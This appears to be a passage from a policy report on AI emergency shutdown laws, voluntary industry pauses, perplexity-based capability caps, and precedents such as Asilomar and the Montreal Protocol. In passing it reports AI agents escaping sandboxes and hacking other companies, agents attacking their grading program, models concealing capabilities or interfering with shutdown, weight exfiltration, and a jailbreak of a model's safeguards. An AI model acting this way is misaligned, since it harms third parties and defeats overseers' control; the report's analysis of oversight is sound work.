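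In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that required a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study, among other things, a kill switch for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change of mind to public alarm after agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other companies. An independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked. The federal bill has no equivalent check, since its inspections take place after an order has been issued. An untested switch may fail when it is needed, and one danger is that a model will interfere with its own shutdown.

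The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as after release. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

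These recommendations are not yet binding. The legislature would still have to define an emergency in law, choose the official who declares one, and settle how courts review an order and when it ends. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on shutdown authority. Newsom leaves office in January, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session.

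The cap on self-improvement is the most ambitious part of the proposal because it would restrain development before anything had gone wrong. Bullock described it as a ban, but the governor's office describes a power to impose a cap. A ban would apply from the day the law took effect, while a power to impose a cap might go unused for years.

Either version needs a way to tell when a company has violated it. The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Suppose a model proposes a new design, writes the code, runs the experiments and picks the best result, and an engineer spends an hour reading a summary before approving it. This process falls outside the definition because it had human input, even though the model did nearly all the work. A usable cap would have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the compute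 AI systems may use for research without a person's approval. Nobody has yet found a measure of automated AI research as clear as the reproduction number is for an epidemic.

A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is less complete. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and were still taking advice on the bill's text. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike Lieu's trigger, this one depends on a judgement about what is likely to happen next, so the government could act before any incident. It would also rule out a shutdown over the coding agent that skipped a check, because nothing serious is about to follow. However, officials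 would have to predict the danger, and a company can always dispute a prediction. The sponsors promise due process, but who decides, how fast a court must rule and when an order expires will depend on the text they write.

The three sponsors would let states adopt stricter rules. Senate negotiators' September draft would instead override state AI laws, while allowing the federal government to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If that approach won, California might lose its shutdown power before ever using it. This would matter well beyond California, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, by the state's own count.

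### What a president can already do

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and asked Congress to act. The statement changed no law, and only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that no vote followed the speech. Sanders's own bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, though the president could still veto it.

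An emergency declaration by the president makes available more than a hundred powers that Congress has placed in other laws, but it gives him no general authority to issue orders. He must name the powers he is using. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but only by a resolution that he can veto.

Congress wrote the main emergency laws without AI in mind, and they fit it poorly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes largely from abroad. He could probably use it against a foreign developer or to cut off foreign customers, but it is a weak basis for shutting down an American company's model that has got out of control in an American data centre. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat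 of one. A lawyer might argue that a data centre is such a facility, but a judge would have to read the law broadly to agree.

The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government have its own orders filled first and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Act contains no obvious power to stop a model from running.

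A president who ordered an AI shutdown without a statute would probably lose in court. In 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress even in a wartime emergency.

However, the government has already taken a frontier model offline by other means. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and have it find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. These controls fall under trade law and do not require a declaration of emergency. They restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Roll Call reports, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls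 later that month.

The episode shows that the government can stop a hosted model quickly when the company complies. But officials used a law meant for something else, and their order about nationality cut off every American user, although the problem was a flaw in the safeguards. Under a law written for AI emergencies, the department could have ordered Anthropic to restrict the hacking capability and leave the rest running.

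All these existing powers depend on a president who wants to use them, and Trump has called the demands for a slowdown in AI a "conspiracy", according to Kuang. An emergency power can be very fast, but it is useless if the official who holds it won't use it, as Brazilian judges found when they ordered lockdowns that President Bolsonaro would not.

### Planning before an emergency

American shutdown bills mostly concern the moment of crisis, while Chinese emergency law starts with prevention. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending the country's general emergency system to advanced AI. The system's four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. China already uses it for hazards such as floods, epidemics and industrial accidents.

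The first two phases still lack concrete procedures for AI, and the paper proposes borrowing them from the safety policies that leading AI companies publish. Under such a policy, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, for example by measuring how much it helps a novice design a pathogen. The policy specifies in advance how the developer must respond to each level of result. A moderate score might require tighter security around the model's weights, and a high score might postpone release. A test result therefore triggers these measures before anyone has been hurt and before officials have begun to debate what to do.

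This is a sensible plan, but it relies heavily on the tests. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A model might also conceal what it can do, which is one of the incidents in Lieu's bill. Companies chose the levels in their own policies, so a government that adopted those levels unchanged would let the industry decide when it is restricted.

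American lawmakers have paid too little attention to recovery after a shutdown. Someone has to find the fault, repair it, test the repair and decide whether the model can return. Lieu's bill preserves evidence by requiring the company to keep the weights and activity records, but it does not provide for the decision to restart.

None of these laws would provide for warning other countries, so some proposals would create an international alert for AI, modelled on the health regulations. The July hack would probably have met at least two of the four criteria that oblige a state to notify WHO of an outbreak. One is that the event is unusual, and OpenAI called the hack unprecedented. Another is the risk of international spread, and an agent that can attack one company over the internet can attack others in any country. A third is the risk of trade restrictions, which the June export controls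 show a dangerous model can also lead to.

The health rules would need at least one change to work for AI. They make the state where an outbreak occurs responsible for reporting it, and that state can usually see its own patients. In July, the victim was the first to announce the attack, and it became clear only later whose agent was responsible. An AI alert would work better if victims, developers and cloud companies all had to report, and someone had the job of matching their reports.

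A low threshold would also produce many alerts. California's government counts dozens of recent incidents in which models left test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If each incident set off international alerts, governments would soon learn to ignore them. Even a well-judged alert might achieve little on its own, just as WHO's COVID-19 declaration achieved little in most of Europe. An international AI alert would be useful mainly to governments that already had the legal power to act on it.

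### What a shutdown order can reach

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs only on servers its developer controls, because the company can cut off every user at once by stopping the programs that run it. No pandemic order was so complete, since lockdowns depended on millions of people obeying them. Lieu has developer-controlled models in mind. In August, he argued that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

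Outsiders can easily see whether a company has closed a public service, but would find it much harder to tell whether its staff are still running the model internally. To check on an internal model, such as the July agent, the department would need the inspections that the bill allows, and inspectors would need to know which computers to look at.

A copy that has left the company's servers is a different problem. The weights of a 500-billion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second the file takes

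8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The company would still have almost the whole of its 15 days to report the incident. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but if the model or a thief has already sent them elsewhere, an order to the company stops only the copies that the company still holds.

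A stolen copy of a model still needs hardware to run. One terabyte of weights would fill the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running many copies would take many times that number. A government that could order cloud companies to search for a particular model and cut it off might therefore limit the damage, but it could do little against someone who had their own chips or was in a country that refused to cooperate.

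The bill would do even less to shut down open-weight models. It covers companies that provide a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes the weights may fall outside it. A large hosting company could receive an order, but hosts below the $500 million threshold could not, and neither could people who had already downloaded the weights. The only reliable emergency measure for an open-weight model is to stop its publication, which means acting before there is an incident to justify it.

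Switching a model off also harms the people who rely on it. A hospital may use it to sort urgent cases, and a power company may use it to predict demand. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it sets the rules for companies. It must also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. These steps are better than a full shutdown in most cases, but they have limits. An earlier version may have the same fault. Customers may also rush to rivals. If one of three equally large providers stops and its customers split evenly between the other two, each suddenly has to handle 50 per cent more work.

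Shutdowns will become more disruptive as more services depend on a few models, and officials will become more reluctant to order them. Regular drills would help, as generator tests do in hospitals, because an operator who has practised working without the model for a day is more likely to have a backup that works.

### Whether emergency rule would become normal

Kevin Frazier objects to the whole direction of this policy. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, he warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could normalise the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials before any emergency occurs.

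California's record partly supports him. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), which advises the state legislature, found that governors can proclaim an emergency even where the ordinary legislative process might have worked. California has no formal process for deciding whether an emergency should continue, and many have stayed open longer than necessary. The legislature also cannot formally object to or end a single part of a governor's emergency measures. The state's COVID-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 to February 2023. A shutdown power added to this system without its own limits could easily last as long.

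The breadth of the federal trigger makes the worry more serious. If a "covered incident" includes any time a system pursues an unintended goal outside a test, such incidents will be common, and the Secretary will nearly always have legal grounds for an order against some large company. A government could then win concessions unrelated to safety by threatening a shutdown, without issuing the order.

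The reply to Frazier is that governments will act in a crisis whether or not a suitable law exists, and that a power defined in advance is easier to limit than an improvised one. The June export controls are good evidence for this, because officials used the law they had and cut off far more people than they intended. A statute written for the purpose can at least specify which official may act, list the permitted measures and let the company challenge them in court.

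The reply seems right, but it only justifies a law that contains limits. Lieu's bill defines fairly well who may issue an order and what it may require, but it doesn't specify when the order ends. Frazier's objection is strong against that omission but weaker against the power itself. Stopping one model for a few days restricts one company and its customers, and the government can reverse it. That is much less intrusive than confining a population to its homes, and it is close to the narrow, reversible precautions Sunstein recommends.

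To meet the objection, an order could expire after perhaps two weeks unless a judge agreed that the danger continued. A federal court can sit at any time of year, so a short limit on AI shutdown orders would avoid the risk that Kentucky's limit carries because the state's legislature is part-time.

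## Pauses that scientists and AI companies set themselves

A shutdown order needs a law and an official willing to sign it, but people who do dangerous work can stop without either. Molecular biologists did so in 1974, and the heads of several AI companies said in September 2026 that they wanted to slow down.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species, and usually copy it by putting it into bacteria. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and give them cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their co-workers found a much simpler way to move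 genes into bacteria, which meant that many more laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they had hardly any data and were acting on a possible danger, as the precautionary principle recommends. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

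About 140 people, most of them biologists, met for four days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some now opposed restrictions, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. Lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable if someone in their laboratories fell ill, which made them take the decision more seriously. The participants agreed to replace the halt with a rule that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment could be physical, using equipment such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Swapping genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature needed little more than ordinary good practice, while work with animal viruses needed much stronger protection. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying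 DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive and keep the inserted DNA under natural conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about 10¹² bacteria, so a spill could still leave

10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000 survivors,

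which is why the guidelines combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH money.

The rules did not stay strict for long. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In an experiment published in 1979, mice that ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected. NIH began relaxing the guidelines around the same time, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest levels of containment. The biologists had followed what Sunstein calls "act, then learn". Because the halt was narrow and short, being too cautious did fairly little harm.

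### Why biologists complied, and what they left out

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. The laboratories depended on public funders such as NIH and Britain's Medical Research Council, which backed the halt. No company had a product to lose, since Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson didn't found Genentech, the first firm built on the technique, until April 1976. Most molecular biology could continue during the halt.

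Competition soon made the rules harder to keep. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Corporate scientists already dominate AI, and Berg himself wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that it is too late for this kind of agreement once they dominate a field.

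Critics have long complained that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. That allowed the scientists to agree in four days, but the omission was serious, because Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

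The other complaint is that the organisers left out the public. They invited journalists but almost nobody to represent laboratory workers or neighbours, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and appointed a board of residents from outside the field to study them. The board recommended allowing the work with a few extra precautions. This is only one case, but it counts against the fear that laypeople would have banned the research.

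### The pause on gain-of-function funding

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Work like this, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability, is called gain-of-function research. Its defenders say it shows which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and its critics say a laboratory leak could start a pandemic. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt in January 2012 but kept it for a year. A funder can also impose a pause on scientists who would not choose one.

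In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House went further and stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The measure stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. The measure didn't apply to privately funded research.

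The definition was also open to argument. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan through the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance. Instead, it required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Even a numerical limit is of little use if only the researchers whose work it would stop can see the results.

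The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a federal panel to weigh the risks and benefits of experiments likely to create or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens. Funding agencies chose which proposals to send to the panel and sent only a handful. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. His order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin, and ended federal funding for such research in countries such as China and Iran. Violators could lose life-science grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the deadline in September 2025.

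Pausing frontier AI this way would be harder, because private investors and customers pay for most of it.

### The September 2026 call to slow down

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months. No leading company did so. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published that year, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever dismissed the idea of preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argued that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

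Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that he changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, might take over much of the internet.

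Amodei does not propose a halt. He wants companies to raise capabilities more slowly, so that research on controlling AI can catch up, and thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
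- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would accept embedded evaluators. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluation but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster. Most of this support was for letting evaluators in, which burdens a company much less than delaying a model. A company that volunteers for scrutiny can also choose its examiners. White notes that Anthropic had decided not to submit its latest model,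 Claude Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

OpenAI says it suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company's claim that this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause did not cover product sales, and on 29 September OpenAI launched a range of products, including a personal assistant, at its annual developers' event. That day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. The pause looks more like a response to an accident than a decision to give the whole field more time.

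### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

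Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. They monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

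These are sensible controls, and a board committee that sees an outside auditor's findings can't easily claim ignorance later. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary and carries no penalties, whereas a university that broke the 1976 guidelines could lose its grants. A company could also comply with all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

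*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for later laws. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and cites a September poll in which 55 per cent of respondents said that slowing AI development would be good. Much of the American public in 2026 wanted more restraint than the accord required, unlike at Asilomar, where scientists were more cautious than most of the public had asked them to be.

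### A limit based on perplexity

A pause needs some way of telling when to stop. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers test it after pretraining, the main stage of training. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

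log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor scores 0, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss.

Pachocki expects new and powerful capabilities to appear when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He suggests that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Under the Asilomar rule, riskier experiments likewise had to wait for better containment.

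Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they want limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

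Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity score reflects those gains. The score also doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems did the research, so it could help enforce a cap on recursive self-improvement, which California has no good way to measure yet.

It might have to work very quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's window, which is 0.02 wide, would have taken eleven months at the old rate. At the new rate it takes

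0.02 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.13 years,

or about 47 days. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good answers. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's post also warns that a cap would encourage companies to get more out of that later stage, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

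OpenAI's models have become more capable with little change in the score. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. More reinforcement learning could also make models less safe. The agents in the July hack tried to break into the program that graded them, and training that rewards high grades can encourage this.

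Developers could also game the score, because it depends on how they cut text into tokens. Suppose a model's negative log-probability for a passage totals 700. If the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens, the model scores 0.70 per token. If it is cut into 800 longer tokens, the model scores 0.875 and looks safely weak, although it predicts the passage just as well. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but the test text is harder to fix. OpenAI used its own private code, and rivals who received it could tune their training to get whatever score they wanted, so a neutral body would have to hold the text and run the tests.

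A flawed cap could still slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with similar perplexity and found that their capabilities rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. If a dangerous capability was a year away, the cap would delay it by about eleven months, close to the extra year Amodei wants. Ivanov doubts the result would transfer neatly, and companies would probably put far more effort into reinforcement learning once a cap was in force.

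Perplexity also lacks the natural dividing line that made the reproduction number useful in the pandemic. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, so any limit would be partly a guess. Companies could use the score as one of several warning signs, alongside tests of the finished model, but it's too weak to justify a pause on its own.

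### When rivals keep going

A company that pauses alone can delay the most advanced AI only by the length of its lead. If it is two months ahead and stops for six, a rival working at the same speed catches up after two months and then takes the lead. During the other four months, the company falls behind without delaying the most advanced AI any further. Pausing alone is still worthwhile when a company finds a dangerous fault in its own model, because repairing the fault makes that model safer whatever the company's rivals do.

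Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has more confidence that companies will follow each other's example. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a good practice, recruits choose it for that reason, and rivals copy the practice to keep up. OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators, which came soon after Anthropic's, fits this account. The mechanism should work well for practices that are cheap and attract staff or customers, but it is much less likely to work for a long delay, because companies that delay would lose customers to those that refuse to join. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. China's foreign ministry dismissed his September call as fearmongering.

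Investors make delay harder still. In its leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Shareholders who pay that price expect very fast growth. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Staying private spares OpenAI some stock-market pressure, but its private investors will still want a return.

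Even if rivals want to slow down together, the law may prevent it. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact to delay better models could count as such an agreement. A safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, although the society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. Pachocki's limits may be easier to defend if each company adopts them separately, but a court could infer an agreement from the regular meetings that the companies promised at the White House.

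The government could remove much of this risk. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust suits. In August 2020 it used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and medicines for the pandemic. Such an agreement would still bind only the companies that chose to join. By November Amodei was asking for legislation instead, including outside audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Legislation would apply to his American competitors whether or not they agreed.

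## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances

An American law on AI would leave companies in other countries free to carry on. Governments had the same problem in the 1980s with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs released in any one country thin the ozone layer over all the others. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined.

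### From a hypothesis to a treaty

CFCs are very stable, which makes them safe to handle but also lets them drift unchanged into the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the world's ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

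Chlorine is not used up when it breaks down ozone, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss when the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. Most other producers did much less. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a UN working group began drafting a treaty in January 1982 but could not agree on its substance. Governments settled for a framework convention, a treaty that sets up cooperation and leaves limits to later agreements called protocols. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to research and to working on future measures, but did not limit any chemical. Canada, the United States and several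 Nordic countries also proposed that a resolution calling for talks on a protocol be adopted alongside the convention.

Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over their Antarctic station were more than a third lower than in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted a loss on that scale. Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirty months after the convention.

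When the delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, they still did not know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected winds or solar activity. In the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol*, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon recalls that aircraft were measuring the chemicals over Antarctica during the signing. The measurements showed the least ozone where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was most abundant. This was strong evidence for chlorine, but the results came out after the delegates had gone home.

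The treaty came before most of the substitutes for CFCs, and helped to create the market for them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1981, though people often say it supported the treaty because it had substitutes ready to sell. In 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits on the growth of CFCs, partly because it feared an American law that would not bind its European rivals. It said substitutes for many uses were about five years away, if prices rose enough to justify them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

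### How the limits work

The first limits were modest. The original text, in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required developed countries to hold five CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. It required only a freeze on halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, from 1992.

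The limits apply to both production and consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit by closing its factories and buying the same gas abroad. Governments multiply the weight of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage a tonne does with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-115 (potential 0.6). The tonnages are invented, but the potentials come from the treaty. The country's total is

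10,000 × 1.0 + 5,000 × 0.6 = 13,000 weighted tonnes.

A 50 per cent limit allows 6,500. The country could meet it by cutting CFC-11 to 3,500 tonnes and still making all of its CFC-115, so it could protect whichever uses are hardest to replace.

The parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". They try for consensus first, but two thirds of those voting can pass one if they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice. It needs no ratification and binds every party, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical usually takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

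Later adjustments turned a modest treaty into a strict one. The original limit on CFCs for developed countries in 1996 was 80 per cent of the baseline. The consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets that limit at zero, except for uses the parties agree are essential and some production for developing countries. Adjustments also replaced a freeze on halons with a limit of zero by 1994.

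The parties must review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The panels present options and leave the policy to governments. The Stimson Center notes that the technology panel recruited experts from industry because new methods had not yet appeared in journals. This gave companies a way to influence the advice, but it also let delegates hear from engineers who had replaced CFCs.

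Each country reports its own figures every year. A committee of ten parties reviews the reports and any failures to comply, and usually offers advice and help first. If that fails, the parties can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. The parties restricted its exports, donors paid to close its plants, and production ended in 2000.

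### Money, trade and exemptions

Developing countries had caused little of the damage and did not want to give up cheap refrigeration. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years. The delay did not satisfy China and India, which stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and neither group can approve spending without the other.

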